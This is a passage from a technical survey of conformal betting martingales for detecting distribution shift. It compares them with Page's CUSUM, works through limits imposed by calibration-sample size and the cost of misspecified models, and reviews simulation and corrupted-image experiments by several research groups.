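Suppose prediction sets with a fixed threshold miss 10% of outcomes for 200 observations, and the miss rate then rises to 12% over the next 1,000 and stays there. If an alarm tests only whether the miss rate is constant, its expected log wealth never exceeds about 1.0, because a constant rate of 12% fits the whole record almost as well as the true, changing rate. The alarm requires wealth of 20, or log wealth of about 3.0, so it will probably never detect the increase.

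## The cost of distribution-free detection compared with parametric detection

An operator who knows how the data are distributed before and after a change can bet on the likelihood ratio, without using ranks or learning how to bet. Few operators know this much, but the best alarm they could build is the benchmark for a distribution-free one. Some of the distribution-free alarm's extra delay comes from dropping the model, but a good deal of it comes from choices that would slow a parametric alarm just as much.

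### CUSUM with known distributions

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the benchmark in 1954, for quality control in factories. Let ℓ_t = log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)) be the log-likelihood ratio of the t-th observation. Page's CUSUM statistic starts at C_0 = 0 and follows

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

and the alarm goes off when C_t reaches log γ. The conformal CUSUM rule has the same form, with a bet on the p-value in place of the likelihood ratio.

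*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives a short proof that the average run length is at least γ. Before the change, ℓ_t is negative on average, so the statistic keeps falling back to zero, and each return starts a new cycle. Within a cycle, exp(C_t) is the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 unit and makes bets that are fair under p₀. Ville's inequality implies that the bettor reaches γ with probability at most 1/γ. The alarm therefore takes at least γ cycles on average, and each cycle lasts at least one observation.

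After the change the statistic rises by D = D(P₁‖P₀) per observation on average, so the delay is about (log γ)/D. The delay is longest when the statistic is at zero at the time of the change, because any higher value is closer to the alarm threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule with an average run length of at least γ can improve on this delay to first order as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at finite γ for the stricter of the two worst-case delays described earlier, which assumes the least favourable data before the change.

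If the data shift from the normal distribution N(0,1) to N(1,1), as when a forecast's errors become biased by one standard deviation, then ℓ_t = x_t − 0.5 and D = 0.5, so the delay for γ = 10,000 is about 18 observations. The threshold log γ = 9.21 is conservative, since by a standard approximation for normal data it gives an average run length of about 64,000. Lowering the threshold to 7.36 would reduce the average run length to 10,000 and shorten the delay by about four observations.

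### Information lost in the score

Reducing observations to scores can lose information, as noted earlier, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas state the loss as a data-processing inequality. If P₀ˢ and P₁ˢ are the distributions of the score before and after the change, then

D(P₁ˢ‖P₀ˢ) ≤ D(P₁‖P₀),

with equality only if the likelihood ratio can be computed from the score. The inequality follows from the betting argument in the first section. Any fair bet on the score is also a fair bet on the observation, so it cannot grow faster than the best bet on the observation.

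The table applies this to the shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1). The last column is log(1/δ)/D for δ = 0.05, the approximate delay for a bettor who knows both distributions and starts betting at the change.

| What the bettor sees | Divergence | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.50 | 6 |
| Whether it exceeds its old 90% point | 0.29 | 10 |
| Its absolute value | 0.16 | 18 |
| Whether the absolute value exceeds its old 90% point | 0.11 | 28 |

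In the second row, the chance of exceeding the old 90% point, 1.28, rises from 10% to 38.9%, and the divergence between those two rates is 0.29. This is close to the largest divergence that any single cut-off can give here, about 0.32. The last row describes the coverage errors of an ordinary symmetric prediction interval, which need almost five times as many observations as the raw errors to detect the shift. Most of that loss comes from taking the absolute value, which discards the sign of the error, the feature that a bias changes most.

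A parametric alarm that sees only coverage errors loses exactly as much, but a conformal alarm that ranks the signed errors loses nothing at this step, because the likelihood ratio increases with x. Absolute errors are the better choice for a symmetric change in spread, as shown earlier. Choosing the score therefore requires some idea of the likely change, although the false-alarm guarantee holds without it.

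### Learning the new distribution

CUSUM requires both the old and new distributions. Parametric detectors that lack the new one must also learn it, which can add delay or computation. Wang and Xie describe two methods. The generalized likelihood ratio is maximized over every possible change time and parameter value, so its memory and computing time generally grow with the length of the stream. Adaptive CUSUM estimates the parameter from earlier observations and plugs the estimate into Page's recursion. In one version, the estimate uses a sliding window whose length has to grow only like √(log γ), more slowly than the detection delay, so learning the parameter does not increase the delay to first order.

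At practical thresholds it does cost something, and the cost depends on how much there is to learn. Suppose a bettor knows that the old distribution is N(0,1) and that the new one is normal with variance 1, but not its mean. She spreads her money over possible means according to N(0,1). If the true new mean is 1, her average log wealth after m observations is

m/2 − ½ log(1 + m),

which reaches 3.0 after about 8 observations, compared with 6 if she knew the mean.

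Suppose she does not assume a normal distribution either. She divides the old distribution into ten equally likely bins and learns how often new observations fall into each. Binning loses little information, because the divergence between the binned distributions is 0.45, so a bettor who knew the ten new probabilities would need about 7 observations. Because she has to learn them, starting with one imaginary observation per bin, her average log wealth reaches 3.0 only after about 16. Dropping the normal assumption therefore doubles the delay for this shift, from 8 observations to 16. She could recover part of this loss by making a weaker assumption, such as only that large values have become more common.

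### Not knowing the old distribution

Unlike the ten-bin bettor, which uses the old distribution itself, a distribution-free alarm has only a sample from it. Kuang and Xia prove that this limits the probability of detection, however long the alarm runs. Let the n calibration scores come from P, every later score come from Q, and the alarm's false-alarm probability be at most δ under every distribution.

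1. For each possible calibration sample d, let φ(d) be the probability that the alarm ever goes off when the stream follows Q.
2. If the calibration sample also came from Q, nothing would have changed, so any alarm would be false. The average of φ(d) over samples from Q is therefore at most δ.
3. This makes φ a test, at level δ, of the hypothesis that the calibration sample came from Q.
4. The probability of detecting the real change is the average of φ(d) over samples from P, which is the power of that test. It cannot exceed the power of the best level-δ test that distinguishes P from Q using n observations.

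An endless stream can reveal Q completely, but it adds nothing to what the n old observations say about P. For a shift from N(0,1) to N(μ,1) the best test is the classical one based on the sample mean, and the ceiling is

Φ(√n × |μ| − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With n = 50 and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations this is Φ(1.41 − 1.645) ≈ 0.41. No distribution-free monitor can detect this shift with a probability above 41%, even if it runs forever. A ceiling of 90% takes about 214 calibration scores for this shift, but only 9 for a shift of one full standard deviation. Real monitors can fall well short of the ceiling, since the best test knows both P and Q.

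If the stream follows the old distribution for its first T observations, the same proof applies with n + T in place of n. A long period before the change therefore raises the upper bound, provided the alarm uses those observations.

The proof uses only the fact that the null hypothesis includes Q. The ceiling therefore also applies to a parametric detector for normal data with variance 1 and an unknown old mean. A detector can exceed the ceiling only if the old mean is known, so the limit comes from the unknown baseline rather than from the lack of a parametric model.

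The same uncertainty lengthens the delay. For a normal mean, comparing m new observations with n old ones gives at most the expected log wealth that m × n/(n + m) new observations would give if the old mean were known. With a known old mean and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the expected log wealth reaches the threshold for δ = 0.05 after 150 new observations. With 1,000 old observations, it takes at least 176 new ones, and with 200 it takes at least 600. With 150 or fewer old observations, the expected log wealth never reaches the threshold.

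### The stricter false-alarm guarantee

Comparisons of conformal martingales with CUSUM often combine the delay from not assuming a model with the delay from a stricter false-alarm guarantee. Martingale alarms usually bound the probability of a false alarm, which leads to a delay of at least about (log T)/D even when the distributions before and after the change are known. CUSUM avoids this delay by controlling only the average run length.

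When the data shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1) after T = 4,000 observations, a fully informed bettor who restarts at every step, with δ = 0.05, must reach a log wealth of 15.9, which takes about 32 observations. CUSUM with γ = 10,000 takes about 18. The bettor needs 14 more observations because its guarantee is stricter.

### Conformal martingales against likelihood ratios

The most precise published comparison is Vovk's study of a coin whose chance of a one rises from 10% to 40% halfway through 10,000 tosses. One benchmark is the 10⁶⁷⁶ that a bettor who knows the old rate could expect. The published version adds a fairer one, the likelihood ratio of the true, changing distribution to a constant rate of 25%. A rate of 25% is the average over the whole record and the hardest constant rate to reject.

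Across a million simulations, the median of this benchmark was 10^274.9. A conformal martingale whose bets used both rates and the time of the change had a median of 10^269.1. That is 98% of the benchmark on the log scale, so ranking the tosses and breaking ties at random lost very little evidence. Nearly all of the gap between the martingale's median and 10^676 comes from allowing for every constant rate.

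The cost of learning varied much more. On a single dataset where the benchmark ended near 10²⁶⁹, Vovk ran three conformal martingales without advance knowledge:

- The Simple Jumper ended at 10⁹⁵.
- The grid of fixed bets described earlier ended at 10¹⁹⁷.
- A mixture whose members each assume a change time, an old rate and a new rate, and adjust their bets as new tosses dilute the reference sample, ended at 10²⁵⁸.

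The best of them had log wealth only about 4% below the benchmark's. But it was designed specifically for a sudden change in a coin's bias, and Vovk presents the study as a first step towards similar work on other kinds of data.

Final wealth after 5,000 new tosses is a poor measure of detection delay. An alarm threshold of 20 is a log wealth of 3.0, which takes about ten tosses to reach after so large a change. Ten new tosses barely alter a reference sample of 5,000, so a well-chosen conformal bet would be almost as fast as the likelihood ratio. Conformal bets are at a greater disadvantage when the history is short. In Vovk's smallest scenario, 100 tosses at 20% precede 1,000 at 50%. By calculation, a bettor who knew the old rate could expect to finish with about 10⁹⁷, while the fairer benchmark comes to about 10⁸. The wealth of every adaptive martingale in that scenario eventually began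 to fall.

The random numbers in the p-values also add noise. On one fixed dataset, the upper quartile of the fully informed martingale's final wealth was about 1,000 times the lower quartile. Averaging many runs on the same data reduces this spread and raises typical wealth, but Vovk shows by simulation that the average is no longer a martingale, because after a rise it tends to rise further.

In their 2024 study of conformal CUSUM, Vovk and colleagues try to show that a conformal alarm can follow the likelihood ratio closely. Their score is the likelihood ratio L, and their betting function f(p) is the value that L exceeds with probability p before the change. For a shift from N(0,1) to N(μ,1) with μ > 0 this gives

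f(p) = exp(μ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − μ²/2).

The bettor converts the p-value back into a normal score and applies the usual likelihood ratio to it. Conformal CUSUM with this bet can use the same thresholds as Page's rule.

For efficiency after the change, they prove a bound for coin tosses only. If the rate changes from θ₀ to θ₁ after N₀ tosses, then with probability at least 1 − ε the conformal log wealth gained during the next N₁ tosses never trails the likelihood ratio's by more than

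B × (log(2/ε) + 5N₁√(log(4/ε)/(2N₀)) + 2.5 × N₁(N₁ + 1)/N₀),

where B is the absolute difference between the log odds of θ₁ and θ₀. The proof counts the tosses on which the two bets disagree. These are rare as long as the frequency of ones in the reference sample is close to θ₀.

The bound stays moderate when N₁ is of the order of √N₀, but it is very loose. A change from 50% to 60% takes about 149 tosses to detect when both rates are known. With 1,000 tosses before the change, the theorem allows the conformal bettor to be 38 behind in log wealth by then, although an alarm requires a log wealth of only 3.0. Reducing the permitted shortfall to 3.0 would take about 117,000 tosses before the change. The simulations are more encouraging, since conformal wealth grew after the change before decay slowed it, both for coins and for normal data. However, these were single runs with 1,000 observations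 before and after the change, and Vovk and colleagues report no average delays.

In 2017, Volkhonskiy and colleagues measured delays on simulated normal data with variance 1 whose mean rose from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2 at observation 100 or 200. They gave the conformal alarms 200 extra training points and compared these alarms with ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, and with what they call oracles, which were given the normal form and the variance but neither mean. The table shows mean delays for a change at observation 100, at thresholds where 5% of runs raised an alarm before the change.

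| New mean | CUSUM, both known | Conformal, likelihood-ratio score | Conformal, nearest-neighbour score | CUSUM oracle, means unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 61.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 10.1 |

With the better score, the conformal alarm took a little over twice as long as fully informed CUSUM. It also beat the oracle by a wide margin, because it used more information about the change. Its score assumed a new mean of around 1, and its betting function came from a practice run in which the mean rose from 0 to exactly 1. The oracle assumed a new mean of around 0.

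The oracle also ignored the 200 training points. Volkhonskiy and colleagues found that including them made practically no difference, but this is hard to reconcile with the oracle's results. Its delay for the smallest shift fell from 62 to 38 observations when the change came 100 observations later. The comparison with fully informed CUSUM is therefore more reliable.

The choice of bet mattered more than the choice between conformal and parametric methods. With the likelihood-ratio score, detecting the smallest shift took 15 observations with the practice-run bet, 33 with a bet learned from the last 100 p-values, and 133 with the fixed mixture over powers.

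### When the parametric model is wrong

The proof that CUSUM has an average run length of at least γ requires the likelihood ratio to have mean 1 before the change, which is true only if the data follow p₀. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM performs worse when its assumed distributions are wrong, but they give no figures. A small calculation shows how badly false-alarm control can fail.

Suppose an operator sets CUSUM to detect a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), with a threshold of log 10,000. Each observation multiplies the bettor's wealth by exp(x − 0.5). If the old data have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average factor is exp((1.5² − 1)/2) ≈ 1.87, so her expected wealth grows by 87% per observation although nothing has changed. The table gives the average run length for several errors in the model. Every row except the last uses the same normal approximation as before.

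| Data before any change | Average run length |
|---|---|
| N(0,1), as assumed | 64,000 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 | 4,500 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | 560 |
| Mean 0.2 | 2,800 |
| Mean 0 and variance 1, but heavy tails | below 4,400 |

On hourly data, a standard deviation of 1.5 raises the false alarm rate from one in seven years to one every three or four weeks. A small baseline can produce the error in the mean, because a mean estimated from 25 observations has a standard error of 0.2. In the last row, the data follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. About one observation in 4,400 exceeds 9.71, which is enough to set off the alarm even when the statistic starts at zero. Under the normal model, an observation that large would practically never occur.

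A conformal CUSUM with the matching betting function has an average run length of about 64,000 in every row, as long as the data are exchangeable.

An operator with a long record of old data can avoid much of the harm from a wrong model by setting the threshold from the record instead. Wang and Xie assume that the old distribution is known because they consider such records common. Where they exist, a parametric statistic with an empirical threshold is a serious competitor to distribution-free detection. With a short record, the operator cannot reliably estimate how often an alarm designed for a run length of 10,000 will go off.

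### Coverage errors are coin tosses

This kind of misspecification cannot affect the record of coverage errors, because each entry is 0 or 1 and the miss rate fully determines its distribution. The earlier coverage bet on a miss rate q is also the likelihood ratio that Page's CUSUM would use for a change from α to q. Among alarms that use only the coverage errors, one that assumes no model for the underlying scores therefore has no disadvantage compared with a parametric one.

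The added delay comes from earlier steps, in which the operator reduces each observation to a hit or a miss and estimates the threshold from a finite sample. For the bias of one standard deviation, recording only hits and misses raised the delay from 6 observations to 28 with symmetric intervals.

Kuang and Xia's argument, applied to the error record, shows the effect of calibration. Suppose the calibration sample has n = 200 scores, α = 0.1, and the alarm tests whether anything has changed since calibration. A long enough record determines the miss rate exactly. If nothing has changed, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 181 across calibration samples, and it exceeds 13.6% for one sample in twenty. With δ = 0.05, the best possible rule therefore raises an alarm when the miss rate is above 13.6%.

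With 200 calibration scores, this rule has only a 24% chance of detecting a shift that raises the miss rate by a fifth whatever the threshold, typically from 10% to 12%. No alarm that uses only the error record and keeps the same guarantee can do better, however long it runs. The maximum chance is 63% with 1,000 scores and about 99% with 5,000. For a shift that doubles the miss rate, the maximum is 94% even with 200 scores. Treating 10% as the known limit on the miss rate removes these maximums, but unlucky calibration samples then cause false alarms again.

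## Experiments with planted shifts

Researchers test alarms by planting a shift. They change the distribution of a data stream at a chosen time and count the observations until the alarm. In most of these experiments, they monitor simulated scores or the uncertainty of an image classifier and do not check whether prediction sets still contain the truth, so relating the delays to coverage takes a further calculation.

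### Sudden shifts in simulated scores

Shaer and colleagues designed the simulations that later papers reuse. They drew 1,000 calibration scores from N(0,1) and monitored scores whose mean was 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations higher. The shift came at the first observation, after a period with no shift, or gradually. With δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and 100 runs per setting, the band method detected shifts faster than a conformal test martingale with a growing reference sample.

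They illustrate the reason with 100 calibration scores, 300 unchanged observations and then 2,000 observations with a mean one standard deviation higher. After the shift, the expected rank of a new score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, stays at 0.76 against the fixed calibration sample. Against the growing sample, it starts at 0.76 but falls to about 0.54 by the end, close to the 0.5 of unchanged data.

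Kuang and Xia reran nine of these settings 1,000 times each and added their own martingale, which uses the exact odds of the next rank. The table shows how many observations each method needed after a sudden change to detect it in 80% of runs. The exact odds use the order feature.

| Shift in the mean | Quiet period | Exact odds | Band method | Growing sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 24 | 30 | 37 |
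| 1.5 | none | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 | none | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 | 200 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| 2 | 600 | 43 | 55 | 61 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 113 | 147 | 167 |

Across all nine settings, including three with gradual drift, the exact odds needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the band method. The fee makes a gap of this size plausible. With 1,000 calibration scores and ρ = 0.1, the fee is 0.039, while a shift of one standard deviation raises the average rank by 0.26, so the fee offsets about 15% of the rise. Splitting the money between the order and dispersion features added at most three observations in these settings.

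Shaer and colleagues also tried a stream in which each value is 0.7 times the previous one plus noise. The band method raised the alarm first and the growing sample second. Pairwise betting, an older method that bets on the order of two successive observations and must estimate the parameters of the process as it goes, was much slower. This stream fluctuates around zero, so its average rank stays at 0.5 in the long run. The winnings probably come from runs of high or low values, which a betting strategy that learns from recent scores can follow. If so, these alarms came from dependence between observations, not from a lasting shift in the mean.

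### The effect of a long quiet period

In the table above, the length of the quiet period, T, affects the detection delay more than the choice of method does. Liu and colleagues varied T from 0 to 4,000, with 100 runs per setting, and compared the band method with their restarted version of it, which starts a new bettor at every step. The table gives median delays for a shift of one standard deviation.

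| Observations before the change | Restarted bets | Band method | Growing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 200 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The band method is slow to detect a shift after 4,000 quiet observations because its bet adapts slowly. Lost wealth does not explain the delay, since Liu and colleagues found that the median log wealth of every method was still between −1 and 0 at the time of the change. The cut-off for small bets had prevented most of the loss. The online Newton step divides each adjustment of the bet by a sum that grows with every observation. After 4,000 quiet observations this sum is about 1,200, so a shift of one standard deviation moves the bet by only about 0.0008 per observation. The method places no bet until the rule proposes one of at least 0.1, which takes roughly 130 observations. Restarted bettors do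 not carry over the sum accumulated before the restart.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the growth of the band method's median delay looks closer to the square root of T than to the roughly linear growth they describe. The delay rises by about 7 observations per 100 quiet ones between T = 200 and T = 600, and by about 4 per 100 after that. Kuang and Xia prove an upper bound of this form on the delay of their own martingale when T is large, and their measurements agree with it. When the quiet period increases from 600 to 4,000 observations, √T grows by a factor of 2.6, and so does the time to 80% detection, from 43 observations to 113.

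For a shift of two standard deviations after 4,000 observations, using the exact odds detects the change 23% faster than the band method, while restarting cuts the band method's median delay from 122 observations to 30. Restarting therefore helps much more than using the exact odds when the calibration sample is large and the change comes late. No experiment here combines restarting with the exact odds.

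Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found a far larger benefit from restarting. They simulated 50 streams for each change time, with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and δ = 0.05. At the latest change times, the restarted alarm was about 350 times as fast as the ordinary conformal test martingale. Both used the power bet with ε = 0.15, which loses 1.05 in log wealth per observation when nothing has changed. After 1,000 observations without a change, the ordinary martingale's wealth is around 10⁻⁴⁵⁵, and it has practically no chance of recovering. They also stopped each stream 5T observations after the change and counted longer delays as 5T, so the factor of 350 depends partly on this cutoff. The fourfold gain that Liu and colleagues measured is a better guide, because the method they compared against had some protection against a long period without change.

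Bhattacharyya and Ramdas ran a second comparison with an average run length of 10,000. The bettor divided her money equally among power bets with five values of ε, from 0.15 to 1. Since ε = 1 means no bet, that share stayed in cash. As in the first comparison, restarting the whole mixture beat the conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules, and its advantage was larger when the change came later. Before the change, the four real bets lose money, so almost all the remaining wealth ends up in cash. Only the restarted mixture moves four-fifths of that wealth back into real bets.

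### Gradual drift

Liu and colleagues simulated gradual drift by raising the mean of the scores steadily after the quiet period. They used 2,000 calibration scores and again 100 runs. The table gives median delays, with drift speed in standard deviations per 100 observations.

| Speed of drift | Restarted, T = 0 | Band method, T = 0 | Restarted, T = 4,000 | Band method, T = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
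| 1.5 | 65 | 64 | 88 | 179 |
| 3 | 41 | 43 | 60 | 142 |
| 5 | 31 | 33 | 47 | 126 |

Without a quiet period, the two methods are equally fast. After a quiet period of 4,000 observations, restarting makes detection of gradual drift 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast, compared with about four times for sudden shifts. The gain is smaller under gradual drift because part of the delay comes from waiting for the shift to become large, which restarting cannot shorten.

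Knowing when the drift starts and which constant bet is best in hindsight doesn't always help. With the slowest drift and T = 0, a bettor with this knowledge needed a median of 76 observations, compared with 65 for the restarted bets. The drift eventually becomes extreme, so the best constant bet for the whole stream is too large at the beginning.

The difference in delay would matter for coverage. Suppose the scores are nonconformity scores and the operator set the threshold at their pre-drift 90th percentile. With the slowest drift, if the alarm comes after 88 observations, the miss rate is about 52% and there have been about 16 more misses than expected at the nominal 10% rate. If it comes after 179 observations, the miss rate is 92% and there have been about 75 extra misses.

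These figures also show that even the slowest "gradual" drift lowers coverage from 90% to 80% within 30 observations. The theory covers declines of this size over 1,000 or 10,000 observations, but these simulations provide no evidence about drift that slow.

### Corrupted images and small calibration samples

The experiments with real images monitor the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels and can be computed without the true labels. The planted shifts come from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two public collections of ordinary photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

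Kuang and Xia calibrated on only 20, 30 or 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, then gave the monitors up to 5,000 images corrupted at the highest severity, with no clean images first. Ten random splits of the data and 15 corruptions gave 150 runs for each calibration size. The table shows how many observations each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of runs.

| Clean images | Fee in the band method | Exact odds | Growing sample | Band method |
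|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 20 images and ρ = 0.05, the bettor can expect to profit only if the average rank of the corrupted images exceeds 0.80, meaning that a corrupted image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one more than 80% of the time. For normally distributed scores, this requires a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the corruption has a weaker effect on entropy, the bettor can't expect to profit, so waiting longer doesn't help. With 50 images, the required average rank falls to 0.69, and the monitor becomes usable.

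Comparing new images with a growing sample carries no penalty, but with 20 calibration images, the sample contains as many corrupted images as clean ones after only 20 observations. The detector has to gather most of its evidence before the contrast between new images and the sample fades, which explains why its detection delay falls so sharply as the calibration sample grows.

The 80% figure pools all the corruptions, so it does not show that any particular corruption would trigger an alarm 80% of the time. A method could reach 80% by always detecting twelve of the corruptions and never detecting the other three. Part of the band method's delay also comes from aiming for validity for most calibration samples, which adds a lot of delay with 20 images.

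### Corrupted images after a long clean period

On ImageNet-C, Shaer and colleagues found that the band method beat the growing sample once it had about 500 calibration images. With 100 images, the band method raised no alarm in 9 of its 150 runs, each on a stream of 37,500 corrupted images, compared with 4 for the growing sample. All 13 failures involved what the benchmark calls digital corruptions, which include changes in contrast and compression. These tend to change the entropy less than noise or blur does.

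In those experiments the corruption began immediately, whereas Liu and colleagues put up to 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones. With 1,000 calibration images and 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 observations for the restarted bets, 245 for the band method and 264 for the growing sample. Within 100 corrupted images, the restarted bets had detected 82% of the shifts, and the other two methods had detected none. For digital corruptions alone, the median delays were 131, 426 and 391 observations, in the same order.

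The restarted bets also look much faster when corruption begins immediately, with a median of 17 observations against 67 for the band method. Most of this gap arises because the band method is set to place no bets on roughly the first 50 images. If its count starts after this warm-up, the two methods are within two observations of each other. When 125 clean images precede the change, the warm-up does not delay detection, and the band method is slightly faster, at 28 observations against 33.

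The methods rank differently when the calibration sample is small. With 100 calibration images and 1,000 clean images before the change, the growing sample had a median delay of 81 observations, the restarted bets 91 and the band method 131. By the change, the growing sample contained 1,100 clean images, while the other two methods still used an allowance for calibration error based on 100. Both often missed an increase in brightness because its effect on the ranks was smaller than this allowance of 0.14. The growing sample detected every shift in this setting. An operator with few calibration data but a long reliable period can therefore do better by adding new observations to the reference sample, despite the risk that they will later hide a change.

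### Calibration drift in a regression model

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests PITMonitor, an alarm that uses true outcomes and is for models that predict a whole distribution instead of a single number. For each outcome, PITMonitor computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the model had assigned to values no higher than the one observed. If a model forecasts a demand of 50 megawatts with a normal error of standard deviation 2 and the outcome is 53, the PIT is 0.93.

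The PITs of a perfectly calibrated model are uniform between 0 and 1. If its forecasts become too narrow, outcomes fall in the tails more often and the PITs collect near 0 and 1. The model's central 90% interval misses the outcome exactly when the PIT is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Each PIT therefore shows whether the outcome fell inside the central interval at every coverage level.

PITMonitor turns these values into an alarm in three steps:

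1. Rank each new PIT among all PITs so far, and randomize the rank to get a conformal p-value.
2. Bet on the p-value with a histogram of all earlier p-values, starting with one imaginary observation in each bin.
3. Start a new bettor at every step s with weight 1/(s(s + 1)), and raise an alarm when their total wealth reaches 1/δ.

These weights limit the false-alarm probability to δ. After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened by choosing the starting point after which the p-values give the strongest evidence against uniformity. PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the PITs keep the same distribution, which need not be uniform, so it does not raise an alarm for a model whose intervals have always been too narrow, but it can raise one when a model's calibration improves.

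Farran compared PITMonitor with all seven drift detectors in the river software library on FriedmanDrift, an artificial regression problem. A neural network trained on 10,000 observations explained 96% of the variance before the drift. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it began. In one scenario, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed everywhere at once. In another, the same kind of change happened over a transition of 500 observations that mixed old and new data. In the third, the change affected only part of the input space and expanded in three abrupt steps.

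PITMonitor's detection rates were competitive with the strongest detectors' in all three scenarios, but its delay was substantially longer under local drift. The seven competitors used the library's default settings, which do not give them a common false-alarm rate. A detector can be faster simply because its threshold is looser, which also produces more false alarms, so the comparison shows how these tools perform with default settings but does not isolate the merits of betting.

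Local drift is probably slow to detect because PITMonitor restarts the wealth of its bettors but not the histogram that determines their bets. When the drift begins, this histogram contains 2,500 p-values from before it and is almost flat, so even a bettor who has just started places small bets. The weights also delay detection, because the bettor who starts after 2,500 observations needs a log wealth of 18.6 to set off the alarm, compared with 15.3 under the weights of Liu and colleagues.

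If the histogram has two bins and the drift initially puts every new p-value in the upper one, expected log wealth reaches the threshold of 18.6 after about 370 observations, compared with about 32 for a fresh histogram. If the same drift affects only 30% of cases, PITMonitor takes about 2,000 observations, and at 25%, expected log wealth does not reach the threshold within the 2,500 observations that remain. Local drift in FriedmanDrift starts in a small region, so the evidence is weakest at the beginning, when the reference sample is still free of new data. Restarting the histogram along with the wealth would keep the false-alarm guarantee and should shorten the delay.

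### Shifts in scores and losses of coverage

The simulations with normal scores and the experiments with corrupted images measured only shifts in scores and involved no prediction sets. PITMonitor tracks calibration, which is closer to coverage, but Farran's study measured its detection rates, false alarms, delays and errors in the estimated time of change. The WATCH experiments and the study of land-use images described earlier did measure coverage errors.

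Kuang and Xia planted three symmetric shifts, each starting at the first observation after 1,000 calibration scores from N(0,1). In one, the standard deviation rose to 1.5. In the other two, it stayed at 1, but the shape changed to a Laplace distribution or a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. After 1,000 more observations, methods that bet on the order of the scores had detected almost none of the shifts, while methods that used the dispersion feature or combined both features had detected almost all of them.

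If these scores were signed forecast errors, the three shifts would affect prediction intervals very differently. The table shows the miss rates of symmetric intervals whose thresholds were exactly right before the shift.

| Distribution after the shift | Miss rate of 90% intervals | Miss rate of 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 27% | 8.6% |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 9.8% | 2.6% |
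| t with three degrees of freedom, standard deviation 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% |

An operator of 90% intervals doesn't need an alarm for the second or third shift, but the same shifts at least double the miss rate of 99% intervals. Whether a detection is useful therefore depends on the promised coverage, which none of the methods in this experiment takes into account.

A corruption can raise image entropy without reducing coverage if the prediction sets grow enough to compensate. In the experiment with artificial fog described earlier, only the heaviest fog consistently reduced coverage by much. Some small-sample monitors raised no alarm when the ImageNet photographs were brightened, but without labels the experiment cannot show whether they missed a harmful shift or correctly raised no alarm for a harmless one. The fastest alarm in the 2021 wine study followed a planted switch from white wines to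 red ones, and it is also unclear whether that switch reduced coverage.

The planted shifts are also large. If the simulated scores are nonconformity scores with a threshold at their pre-shift 90th percentile, even the smallest sudden shift in the Gaussian simulations, one standard deviation, raises the miss rate from 10% to 39%. A shift of 0.44 standard deviations would double the miss rate to 20%, and a shift of 0.11 would raise it to 12%. With 1,000 calibration scores, a shift of 0.11 raises the average rank by 0.030, which is less than the band method's margin of 0.039. The method would typically never detect this shift, and experiments with shifts of one standard deviation or more do not reveal that failure.

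### False alarms in streams without a shift

Researchers also ran the alarms on streams with no planted shift. Shaer and colleagues confirmed that a bettor who uses a fixed calibration sample but treats the ranks as independent exceeds the permitted 5% false-alarm rate, even with large samples. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,100 unchanged streams of 4,500 observations, with calibration sizes from 10 to 5,000. The restarted bets raised two false alarms and the band method raised three. Kuang and Xia simulated 10,000 streams of 20,000 observations for each calibration size. Their own martingales came closest to the permitted 5%, so they were less conservative than the other methods.

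On clean ImageNet photographs, the restarted bets raised one false alarm in 300 streams, the band method raised none, and the growing sample raised one in 1% to 3% of streams, depending on the calibration size. The experiments with corruptions contain one apparent violation, a 10% false-alarm rate for the growing sample with 4,000 calibration images. Liu and colleagues used ten random orderings of the clean images and followed each with all 15 corruptions, so a single false alarm on one ordering is counted in 15 of the 150 runs.

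A deployed camera might trigger more false alarms than the low rates on photographs suggest. The researchers shuffled the images before each run, which made the clean stream exchangeable by construction. Frames from a real camera are not exchangeable, because it records day and night and successive frames resemble each other.

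## Recorded streams, failed assumptions and responses to an alarm

The order of a recorded stream nearly always matters, unlike that of shuffled photographs or simulated scores. Demand at noon resembles demand at one o'clock, and a forecast that is too low today is often too low tomorrow. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a conformal test martingale behaves on such data and what happens to a forecasting system that acts on its alarms.

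Han and colleagues used three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five public records, two of transformer oil temperature and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At every step, each model forecasts the next 96 values. A small filter called an adapter, with a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 forecasts, corrects them as outcomes arrive. The errors that train the adapter also update the martingale, an arrangement they call self-monitored adaptation.

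### Forecasts that share outcomes

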